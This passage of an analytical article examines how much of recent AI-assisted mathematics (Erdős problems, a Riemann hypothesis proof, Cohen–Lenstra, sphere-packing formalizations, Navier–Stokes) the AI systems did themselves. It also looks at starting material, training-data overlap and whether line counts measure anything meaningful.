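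The team also published a "human-AI interaction card" for the paper, a record of who contributed what and in which order. It lists three requests from people, each for the eigenweights of one family of groups, and a correct solution from Aletheia after each request. People chose the problem and the order of work, Aletheia supplied the mathematics, and a person wrote the paper. The A grade is fair as long as readers know that choosing the problem doesn't count against autonomy on this scale.

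The card is even more useful for collaborations. In a project on networks of interacting particles, Aletheia proposed the strategy and two mathematicians worked out the proofs, some of which they found without its help. The result is a C2, but it would also be a C2 if their roles had been reversed, so anyone who wants to know whether a model can find strategies has to look at the card.

An A grade can also leave out a lot of human work. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia for a week on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's verifier accepted 212 answers. A group of mathematicians, mostly from other specialities, had narrowed these down by 21 December, and experts then examined the rest. Of the 200 answers they could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. The other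 13 were good, but nine of them were already in the literature. The team gave the new solutions an A because people had corrected only minor inaccuracies in them, though people had also been needed to identify the correct answers among the 212.

Lean can now do part of this sorting. It would have rejected the flawed proofs, though not necessarily the 50 misreadings.

### Tao's record of Erdős problems

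Terence Tao started a public wiki that records what AI has contributed to Erdős's problems. His comments on individual problems show why it helps to describe a contribution in words. He wrote that AI solved problem 728 "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. The solution follows the spirit of the problem as the database's community reconstructed it. Tao knew of no earlier publication of the result, though similar results with similar proofs exist.

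On DeepMind's scale, the solution would get an A if the feedback was minor and a C if it was essential. It isn't clear from Tao's description which it was, but the description does mention the feedback, which an A alone would hide. A wiki is also easy to amend, which helps when someone announces a new AI solution and the literature turns out to contain one already. Feng and colleagues list four Erdős problems where this happened. But descriptions are hard to add up or compare. A wiki of solutions also gives little information about how often the same systems fail, which is why DeepMind's team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems.

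### The Riemann hypothesis

The most important AI-assisted proof so far is also one of the hardest to grade. The zeta function is a formula that encodes the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. If they do, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the hypothesis, made with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes Alpöge as a serious number theorist and a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic.

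Most of what outsiders know about the division of labour comes from that note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, and at most 10 if each is repeated ten times. To show that a set of points is small, one therefore builds a polynomial that has each point as a root many times over. Mathematicians call the number of repeats the multiplicity and detect it by differentiating. This fails for the original hypothesis because one cannot differentiate a whole number.

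Alpöge had noticed two different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, one of them already new, and wanted to combine them. Alpöge then steered the work to a setting closer to the real problem, where Alpöge and Claude began to use theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard way to turn one highly symmetric function into another, and in this proof each lift stands in for one repeat of a root. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested chaining together √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge cites this suggestion as one of dozens of such moments and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

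The timeline in Alpöge's note covers about six weeks. It starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions. Torres, citing Kakaes, says the work took months. Both could be right if the longer figure includes Alpöge's work with Claude on a broad range of mathematics "in recent months", which the note also mentions. The timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that another company's result helped too.

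Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean code, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement that the code's only direct dependency is Mathlib. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) notes that the endorsement covers the classical hypothesis, while the code also proves a generalization.

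Lean code doesn't record who thought of a step, and there is no paper where the two might have explained it, so some of the six questions have much better answers than others. Alpöge chose the problem, having been drawn to it since student days. Both supplied ideas. Alpöge set the direction early on, but it's unclear from the note who set it later. Outsiders know little about who corrected errors or how many attempts failed. The kernel confirmed that the proof was complete, and Alpöge discussed the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's leadership.

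On DeepMind's scale this is a C4, a collaboration on a landmark. The C would be the same whether Alpöge had contributed nine tenths of the ideas or one tenth. The account also comes from Alpöge, whose employer sells the AI used in the work. Feng and colleagues warn that AI companies have an obvious incentive to exaggerate, and that mathematicians now get more attention if they overstate what AI did for them. But mathematicians also want credit for their own ideas, and anyone who proves the Riemann hypothesis will get attention with or without AI. Alpöge's specific claims, such as the one about √X, are more credible than the general praise because they could be checked against the conversation logs.

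### One system with and without a guide

Within eight days Google posted results from the same multi-agent system, Cogentic, with two very different levels of human involvement. The first batch, six papers, appeared on 25 November. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people wrote only the initial prompt. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) cites the repository's more exact description, that Cogentic worked from the original problem statements and no mathematician took part. One paper gives a method that is faster in theory for splitting large numbers into primes, improving a proven bound that had stood since 1992. Another reduces the error of fast approximate solutions to two-player games from above 1/3 to 1/5.

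The second batch, on 2 December, proved a case of a famous conjecture. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. For example, if √−5 counts as a number, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits further. A system's class group measures how badly unique factorization fails there. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made predictions about class groups across all the systems that come from adding the square root of a negative number. One prediction is that a class group contains, on average, two elements that give the neutral element when five copies are combined, counting the neutral element itself.

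In 1971, Davenport and Heilbronn proved the corresponding statement for three instead of five. For five, nobody had shown even that the average stays finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Cogentic proved that the average is exactly 2. A companion paper shows that the size of the class group is a multiple of three for a positive share of these number systems.

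This time Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and DeepMind, guided Cogentic and was the only human collaborator. He also used Aletheia 2, a newer version of DeepMind's agent. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) relays the lab's account that the system produced both the initial discovery and the later advances "under Pagano's guidance". Pagano wrote his doctoral thesis under Lenstra, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026), so he knew the subject extremely well.

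"Guidance" could mean that Pagano picked the conjecture and told the agents to keep going, which would make the result an A. It could also mean that Pagano proposed how to prove it. The last part of the proof uses homogeneous dynamics, the study of motion on spaces of lattices, which number theorists seldom apply to this kind of question. If Pagano suggested using it, the result is a C. DeepMind had posted the two papers by 5 December, but not the Lean code.

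We can't tell from the two batches whether Cogentic can improve known bounds by itself but needs a specialist for a famous conjecture. The problems differ, people picked them, and Google hasn't said whether Cogentic also tried the Cohen–Lenstra problem without Pagano. If it tried and failed, Pagano's guidance mattered a great deal.

In the table below, only the first grade is DeepMind's own. The others apply its definitions to what labs and participants have made public.

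| Result | What people did | Autonomy | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | Asked three questions and wrote the paper | A | Very little, since the prompts are public |
| Erdős problem 728 | Gave feedback on a first attempt | A or C | What the feedback said |
| Most of OpenAI's October results | Wrote one prompt for each | A | Ideas or hints in the prompts |
| Cogentic's six papers | Supplied the problem statements | A | Hints in the prompts |
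| Cohen–Lenstra case | Guided the agents | A or C | Who proposed the main steps |
| Riemann hypothesis | Chose the problem, brought two ideas together and steered towards the right setting | C | Probably nothing, though logs would show who contributed more |

The scale in *The Agentic Researcher* separates these cases less well. Most of them would be at or near its top level, because that level can include both a researcher who contributes only a good question and one who contributes the main idea.

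### What an expert's guidance does to the evidence

The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone than an unguided proof would have been. Choosing among many possible approaches is one of the hardest parts of research, and a specialist made at least the early choices. An unguided run might also have spent days on a dead end that Alpöge recognized within minutes, or failed because of it. The Erdős test shows how much such judgement can matter, since its 13 good answers among 200 were valuable mainly to a team that could find them. Aletheia's model was much weaker than those of late 2026, and the kernel can now reject invalid proofs, but it will still accept a valid lemma that doesn't help prove the theorem.

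But expert guidance alone can't explain the result. Number theorists had plenty of expertise before Claude existed, yet the hypothesis stayed open for 167 years. By Alpöge's account, Claude did far more than carry out instructions, since the length of the chain was an idea rather than a calculation someone had assigned. Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who compiled the proof, called it "a human triumph" and said the most important step may have been building a machine that can think.

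Working with an expert also requires an ability that a single prompt hardly tests. The model has to take a half-formed analogy, work out what it would mean in a much harder setting and reply with something the expert can use. A model might be very good at this and still poor at choosing its own direction. A collaboration can test that too, as in the particle project, where Aletheia supplied the strategy.

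How much to discount a guided result depends on how few people could have given the guidance. If any graduate student in number theory could have given Alpöge's hints, the proof is almost as strong evidence of Claude's ability as an unguided one would be. If the hints took Alpöge's particular insight into the toy setting, the proof is mainly evidence of what a team with an exceptional member can do. A lab could test this by giving the bare statement to a model with no access to mathematics from after September 2026. If the model failed, the lab could add Alpöge's hints one by one until the model succeeded. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests a similar test, in which researchers train a model only on mathematics up to a certain date and compare its discoveries with those people made afterwards.

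VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) stated in late November that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. That is true of the Riemann proof, but for Cogentic's six papers, posted two days earlier, people chose the problems and, by Google's account, supplied no strategy. Results like Cogentic's are better evidence of what a model can do unaided, even though the theorems are less famous, while the Riemann proof is better evidence of what a model and an expert can achieve together. AI companies employ many experts, so what models and experts can do together matters at least as much for what these companies will accomplish in the near future.

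### Prompts, logs and failed runs

A lab could answer most of the six questions by publishing three things: the prompts, a log of every human intervention, and a list of the runs that failed. An invented log for the Harrow project from the first section might include these entries:

| Time | What a person did | What kind of input it was |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | Stated the theorem and attached Harrow's paper | Problem and starting material |
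| Day 3, 16:20 | Wrote that lemma 40 looks false for n = 2 | Correction |
| Day 5, 02:10 | Restarted the server after a crash | Restart |
| Day 6, 11:45 | Wrote that the agents should drop geometry and try induction | Priority, perhaps also an idea |

"Three brief interventions in nine days" would be an accurate summary for a press release, but readers would need the log to learn that one of them was a restart and another may have saved the project. The log should record the exact words of each message, along with the agents' output just before and after it. Whether "try induction", in the last entry, was a routine suggestion or the key to the proof depends on what the agents had already considered.

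Some labs already publish part of this. Feng and colleagues propose that labs release at least the most important raw prompts and outputs for results graded C or A, and DeepMind keeps an online archive of Aletheia's prompts and outputs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the archive has grown since its first release and that two of the outputs did not come from Aletheia. DeepMind labels those two, which helps because two of its interaction cards credit a step to a different system, Gemini 3 Deep Think. Anthropic published an annotated timeline of the Fermat run with extracts from Claude's reasoning. Selections like these show how a successful idea arose, but they are less useful for finding out how often people stepped in, because the company decides what to include.

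Accounts of these projects leave out failures more often than anything else. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* gives unusually specific figures for the August result, which raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude went through 650 ideas that didn't work, then coordinated about 60 subagents, and generated 31 million tokens over two sessions. Those ideas failed within a project that succeeded, so a reader would also want to know how many other sessions, on this problem or similar ones, produced nothing.

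Contest results also need to be reported with how much people did. In February 2026 the First Proof challenge gave teams a week to have their models solve ten research questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models worked with varying levels of autonomy, so two teams with the same score may have shown quite different things about their models.

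Labs have reasons not to publish the full record, because months of conversation between a mathematician and a model will contain unpublished ideas for other papers and perhaps details of an unreleased model. An outside mathematician could instead read the record in confidence and report who chose, proposed, corrected and restarted what. For the Cohen–Lenstra proof, they could probably learn within an afternoon where the homogeneous dynamics came from by reading Pagano's messages. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could probably learn where √X came from by reading the exchanges just before Claude proposed it.

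The Navier–Stokes dispute is harder to resolve this way. OpenAI's dated prompt would show whether anyone had written Buckmaster and Alpöge's method into it, but not whether a rumour had led OpenAI to choose the problem or whether the model had picked up the method before the run began.

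## What the system was given before it started

Even a complete log of a run leaves out what the system had when the run began. This starting material is everything the lab gave the system or the system could find for itself, such as proofs, plans, code, libraries and hints. The table lists the main kinds, roughly in order of how much work they save.

| Starting material | What the system still has to do |
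|---|---|
| Bare statement | Find a proof and formalize everything it needs that Mathlib lacks |
| Published proof | Fill in skipped steps, formalize the results it cites and choose definitions |
| Detailed exposition | Choose definitions and divide the argument into small pieces |
| Blueprint | State each piece in Lean and prove it |
| Partly finished code | Prove the pieces that are left |
| Someone's unpublished idea | Whatever the idea leaves open |

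An unpublished idea comes last because it can turn a problem that nobody knew how to solve into a routine one, though most ideas help far less. Projects often combine several kinds of input. The invented Harrow project started with both a published proof and a human-written plan, so even its nine days without intervention relied on earlier human work.

Some starting material shouldn't count against a result. Mathlib and the published literature will be available to the next project too, and human mathematicians also build on published work. A blueprint is different because people have to write a new one for every theorem. Forecasts of how much mathematics AI will formalize next year should therefore consider how much of the starting material people prepared specially for the project. Judging whether AI can come up with new ideas also requires checking the literature, since the main idea may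 already be in it.

### Three projects by the same system

Between September 2025 and February 2026, the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had formalized three theorems. Gauss had a different amount of help each time, so the projects are close to a natural experiment.

The first was the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given size and puts a tight limit on the error. Math, Inc. says the result runs to about 25,000 lines and credits most of it to Gauss, with "targeted human scaffolding". The company's Poiroux (2025) described this scaffolding to other Lean users in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. People wrote the blueprint. When Gauss failed to prove a statement, it returned an analysis of whether the formal version was wrong, the step was too big, or the blueprint's statement was false. A mathematician then revised the blueprint,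 often by adding intermediate statements, which for one fact about an antiderivative grew into a whole network of lemmas.

Gauss generated four of the seven main files. The other three came from the volunteers' project on the ordinary prime number theorem, and Math, Inc. changed a few statements in them and used Gauss to repair the proofs. (The Fermat proof also includes files adapted from human projects.) In the discussion, Adam Topaz found the result impressive but thought it "pretty generous" to call the blueprint high-level, because an ordinary proof would leave most of its lemmas implicit.

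The second theorem gives the greatest density at which equal balls can fill eight-dimensional space, π⁴/384, or about 25%. Balls centred on a regular grid called the E8 lattice achieve it. Maryna Viazovska proved this in 2016 with a method due to Cohn and Elkies. They had shown that a function gives an upper limit on the density of every packing if it meets two main conditions. The function must never be positive at a distance of 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform, which breaks it down into waves, must never be negative. Viazovska constructed a function that gives an upper limit equal to the density of the E8 packing. Her function combines two parts, one that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged and one whose sign the transform reverses.

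Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, started to formalize the proof in early 2024. When Gauss took over, the team had a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, including the statement of the theorem and the construction of Viazovska's function (Hariharan, Birkbeck et al., 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*). It had also replaced one part of the original argument with a proof by Seewoo Lee that looked easier to formalize. The team had not yet proved how the Fourier transform acts on the function's two parts. That proof involves integrating along a path that touches a line where the functions are undefined, and Mathlib lacked the tools for it. Gauss took five days to prove this and everything else that was missing.

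In *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread that Hariharan (2026) opened, Poiroux wrote that this time nobody had adjusted the blueprint or given Gauss mathematical hints. People had asked it to move the code to a newer version of Lean, reorganize the files and correct one of the team's tactics. Chris Birkbeck, a member of the team, thought that people had written all the key definitions. An AI tool counted 161 definitions that Gauss had added, and these looked mostly basic.

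Gauss therefore worked for five days without mathematical help, but it depended on almost two years of human planning. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, the team had expected to need six more months with existing tools. By that estimate, the project was already about four fifths complete in calendar time. Taking five days instead of six months is a very large speedup, but comparing five days with the length of the whole project credits Gauss with work that people had done.

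Nobody wrote a blueprint for the third theorem, the same problem in 24 dimensions. Math, Inc. reports that Gauss used only the original paper as input, searched the literature as needed, and finished in two weeks.

| Theorem | Material for the project | Human help with the mathematics | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | Blueprint and three files from a human project | Revised the blueprint where Gauss got stuck | About three weeks |
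| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Blueprint and 20,000 lines of Lean | None during the run | Five days |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | The paper, and probably the code for dimension 8 | None reported | Two weeks |

Within about five months, Gauss went from needing people to break up difficult steps to formalizing a research paper by itself. Most of this improvement probably came from a better system. Math, Inc. had developed a new version before the dimension 8 run, and the sphere packing team considered it significantly more powerful than the version they had seen in the autumn. But because the system changed along with the starting material, the three projects can't show how much a blueprint helps.

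The comparison between the two sphere packing proofs has a different weakness, because dimension 24 came after dimension 8. The team's definitions of a packing and its density, and the Cohn–Elkies bound, work in any dimension. Math, Inc. counts both proofs as one formalization that grew, so "only the paper" probably means that the paper was the only new input. The mathematics carries over too. *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (2017), by Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Danylo Radchenko and Viazovska, uses a function analogous to the one for dimension 8. The five mathematicians needed only about a week to find their proof once they had Viazovska's. It would be more informative to give the same version of Gauss only Mathlib and the paper on dimension 8.

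Hariharan's team had planned a similar test for a workshop in December 2025. The team wanted to give several companies' agents the same three pieces of the proof, written in ordinary language, and the same fixed time limit. The agents would have only the project's code and Mathlib as context. For fairness, the organizers asked for direct access to the models. The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* reports that only one company was willing and able to take part, so the team postponed the test.

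Published line counts for these projects disagree. Hariharan and colleagues write that Gauss expanded the dimension 8 code from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and that a clean-up reduced it to 60,000. Math, Inc. counts 70,000 lines before dimension 24 was added and about 200,000 afterward. The difference of about 130,000 is close to the 120,000 that Poiroux gave for dimension 24 in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* attributes more than 200,000 lines to dimension 24 alone, probably because its writer mistook the total for the dimension 24 count.

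### The dispute over credit

The sphere packing team learned only afterwards that Gauss had finished the team's project. In the autumn of 2025, Math, Inc. told the team that Gauss had replaced 30 `sorry` placeholders with proofs, including one for an integral that had troubled the team for months. The company contributed some of these proofs and then stopped writing to the team. On 30 January 2026, its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and asked for help with dimension 24. When Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, Han replied that Gauss had already done so.

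Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, described the team's reaction a few weeks later in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026). He writes that Math, Inc. chose to work in secret, and repeats a colleague's phrase for what it did, "drive-by proving". The team worried that the company would present the proof as a success for AI alone, which would have been unfair to the mostly early-career researchers who had planned it. It worried even more that the company would declare the project finished. Avigad considers the formalization by itself "close to worthless". Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library that others could use.

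Poiroux told Scientific American that Math, Inc. was too small to work on the team's project while improving Gauss, so it focused on Gauss. It then tried the new version on dimension 8 and was surprised to get a complete proof. Poiroux admitted that "in the excitement" the company had not fully considered the consequences. Poiroux also understood why its silence looked deliberate and promised more care in future. Hariharan said that part of the remaining work had been meant for a student's thesis.

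The two sides agreed on a joint announcement, and Math, Inc. credited the team's blueprint and code in its own announcement. Avigad acknowledges that the company cooperated on this and promised to help clean up the code. Silicon Reckoner's *This year's NASEM meeting* was less forgiving, and compared putting Han on a conference programme to inviting a bank robber to discuss the future of banking.

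Neither side disputes what Gauss started with, so the quarrel doesn't weaken the evidence about its ability. But it does show how easily accounts can leave out the starting material. For example, Poiroux's remark to Scientific American that the company "took Viazovska's eight-dimensional proof as a test" omits both the blueprint and the 20,000 lines of code.

### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

Even when a result has no earlier proof, a system can start from other people's partial results, or even from news that the problem is close to a solution. Both contributed to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can if a suitable smooth outside force acts on it, which counts as an answer under the official description of the problem.

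Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked for several years on fluids subject to outside forces. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then used language models, including OpenAI's, to extend their method. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that, under a smooth force, speeds can become infinite in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's solution also relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy.

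OpenAI describes its run in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. They set a new internal model to work on all the problems that were still open. Some groups of agents tried to prove that infinite speeds never occur in the Navier–Stokes equations, and others looked for a case in which they do. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

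Nearly 100 agents first solved a version of the Euler problem that has no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents there from the other problems. About 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the solution cost "millions of dollars".

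Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster says that OpenAI told them its model had not looked up user data, but did not answer whether the model had been trained on their sessions. Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof used an outside force, an approach hardly anyone else was taking, and doubted that a model given only the problem would arrive at it within days. Buckmaster makes no accusation in the statement, and writes of not knowing whether OpenAI used the pair's data.

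OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result involves no outside force. It first said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. This later statement is firmer, but it covers only Buckmaster's prompts and only a period that includes August, when the pair made their decisive progress, and not the earlier months of their work.

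The choice of approach is weak evidence of a leak. The official problem includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI says it assigned every version to some group of agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their strategy, so the model could have learned of it without seeing anyone's drafts. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so they can't check whether the drafts contributed anything more.

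The two sides also disagree about what happened in private talks before the announcement. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI offered Buckmaster sole authorship of a paper on the result, and that its researcher Sébastien Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's denial and an apology for one remark. OpenAI says it offered the pair a joint announcement that would recognize their priority. This dispute is about the company's conduct and is hardly relevant to judging its model.

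Even if nothing leaked, the rumour prompted OpenAI to start. An anonymous commenter under Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems and approaches are within reach, and that people had already found the path OpenAI's agents explored. The agents tried all the open Millennium problems and solved the one for which people had a promising strategy, which fits this argument. But the other problems got much less effort, because OpenAI moved agents away from them after the Euler result. The remaining gap also looked large to the people who knew the strategy best, and Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock".

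### Open problems with published answers

Sometimes the starting material includes the answer, and nobody notices. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten of Paul Erdős's problems that were "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and Weil later deleted his post. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution, Futurism reported.

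The searches were impressive. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), an OpenAI-led collection of case studies, describes several. In one, the solution was in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and proves a more general theorem using different terminology. In another, it was a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it had appeared in an earlier paper in German. Finding such passages takes mathematical understanding, but it is a different ability from solving an open problem.

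A model can also reproduce a published proof without anyone asking it to search. In the same collection, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 a question about networks of n points. Suppose a "check" is a set of links, and a group of points fails the check if an odd number of the links among its members belong to the set. How many checks are needed for every group of two or more points to fail at least one? A simple argument shows that n are enough. After several wrong attempts, GPT-5 gave an elegant proof that at least n/2, rounded down, are necessary. The two researchers then found a construction showing that this number is enough. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was exactly Alon's, but it had not mentioned him. The researchers had supplied only the question, but the answer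 had probably been in GPT-5's training data.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". In the test of 700 Erdős problems, they first counted eight of the 13 good answers as already published. They later raised the count to nine, presumably because an earlier solution to one more problem was found. They concluded that the problems their system resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

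Tao's wiki of AI contributions gives a rough idea of how often a solution that looks new turns out to have a precedent. *From Solvers to Research* counted about 60 solutions on the wiki in which people played no significant part and nobody had found comparable earlier work. For about 25 more, someone found comparable work only afterwards. So roughly three in ten of the solutions that looked new at first had a precedent. The share may rise as people keep searching, though "comparable" work doesn't always contain the same proof. An overlooked precedent is much less likely for a famous problem, because many experts would know of a solution.

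### What to ask about sources, training data and leaked ideas

These cases suggest five questions about any announced result:

1. **What exactly did the system receive?** Poiroux identified the version of the sphere packing code from which Gauss started, so anyone can compare it with the finished proof. Prompts matter even when they contain no mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got little out of GPT-5.2 when they told it that nobody knew the answer to a problem, so they learned to make problems sound easier.
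2. **What could it look up, and what did it inherit from earlier runs?** OpenAI's agents had a stored copy of the internet, whose date OpenAI's announcement does not give, and later the Euler solution. Gauss probably had its own code for dimension 8.
3. **What had the model learned in training?** The lab should give the date of the latest training data and say whether the data included users' conversations. Researchers can also choose problems whose answers nobody has published. The ten questions in the First Proof challenge came from mathematicians who had proofs of about five pages each and had not released them. Avigad reports that DeepMind's Aletheia solved six.
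4. **Who else was working on the problem, and what had the lab heard?** A lab may know that a rival has succeeded, or which method the rival used. Knowing the method usually saves far more work, so "we had heard a rumour" is not a full answer.
5. **Who has looked for an earlier solution?** Barreto and Price announced on Christmas Day 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333, and within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Bloom and Tao had already begun to post reports of searches in which language models found nothing, which are useful but not conclusive. Even the compilers of *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark built from open research problems, had to remove one when a second review showed that its answer was already in the literature.

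## What lines of code and theorem counts measure

What a project can reuse affects the length of its code, in large projects as well as in the small theorem about odd numbers. A proof of four million lines may be longer than a proof of one million because it contains more mathematics, because its agents had less to build on, or because they wrote less concisely.

### Why the same mathematics takes more or fewer lines

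Sphere packing shows how much editing alone can change the line count while the main theorems stay the same. Math, Inc. (2026) had Gauss shorten its own code before release, from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. *Formalizing modular forms* (Loeffler, 2026) reports that the dimension 8 part went from about 80,000 lines when Gauss finished it to 50,000 by April.

Boilerplate and duplicate definitions make code longer without adding mathematics. Script-generated boilerplate makes up about a fifth of the Fermat proof. Agents working in parallel define the same object more than once. In Meta's combinatorics project, Gloeckle and colleagues found three separate definitions of an N-partition, a list of N whole numbers that never increases. The system then produced a shared definition, which brought the total to four. Two of the three files switched to it, but the third had 8,000 lines that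 relied on its own version, so the agents proved the two versions equivalent and kept both.

Building projects separately can also inflate these counts. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a Lean library that agents built from 26 textbooks, with a separate project for each book. Three of the books are courses by the same number theorist, so a lemma that all three need may appear in the library three times.

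Proofs also take more lines when the proof checker lacks automation. The proof assistant Isabelle has a tool called sledgehammer, which searches for a proof of a small step and supplies a short command that reproduces it. Megalodon, a much simpler proof checker, can't turn the results of such a search into a proof, so a model has to write out the steps itself.

Dead ends can waste the most lines. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) had an agent formalize James Munkres's textbook *Topology* in Megalodon. The book's Tietze extension theorem extends a continuous function from part of a space to the whole space. The textbook proof adds up infinitely many corrections, using facts that the book covers only later. The agent wrote out the corrections one at a time, up to the twelfth, without first proving those facts, and the proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408 in about four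 hours. The agent then changed course and proved the missing facts. The finished proof has 10,369 lines, and Urban estimates that about 6,000 lines written along the way were of no use to it. Urban's instructions may also have encouraged length. After the agent accidentally threw away 9,000 lines of work, Urban required it to justify any version shorter than the previous one.

Even without such a rule, agents delete less than humans do. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) replayed the histories of nine human Lean projects, giving three models the project as it stood at each saved change and asking them to take the next step. The humans had removed about one definition for every two they added. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed one for every three, Claude Opus 4.6 one for every 11 and GPT-5.2 one for every 36. Between 59%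 and 92% of the definitions the models modified contained a `sorry`, compared with 19% for the humans. But "take the next step" could reasonably mean filling gaps, and Gauss's clean-up suggests that agents will shorten code if asked.

### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal text it formalizes. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who designed one of the first proof checkers in the 1960s. If both lengths are in lines, a factor of 10 means that each line of the informal text became ten lines of code on average.

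*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents formalized the same chapters of Munkres's textbook again, this time in Isabelle, so the two versions can be compared directly. The chapters take up 7,956 lines in LaTeX, the format in which mathematicians type their papers. The Isabelle version has 85,472 lines, about 11 times as many, and Urban's has about 160,000, about 20 times as many.

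The Isabelle agents had sledgehammer and a large library of real analysis, while Urban's agent started from basic set theory and a construction of the real numbers. Urban's version also includes many exercises and still had significant gaps. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the Isabelle agents wrote twice as efficiently.

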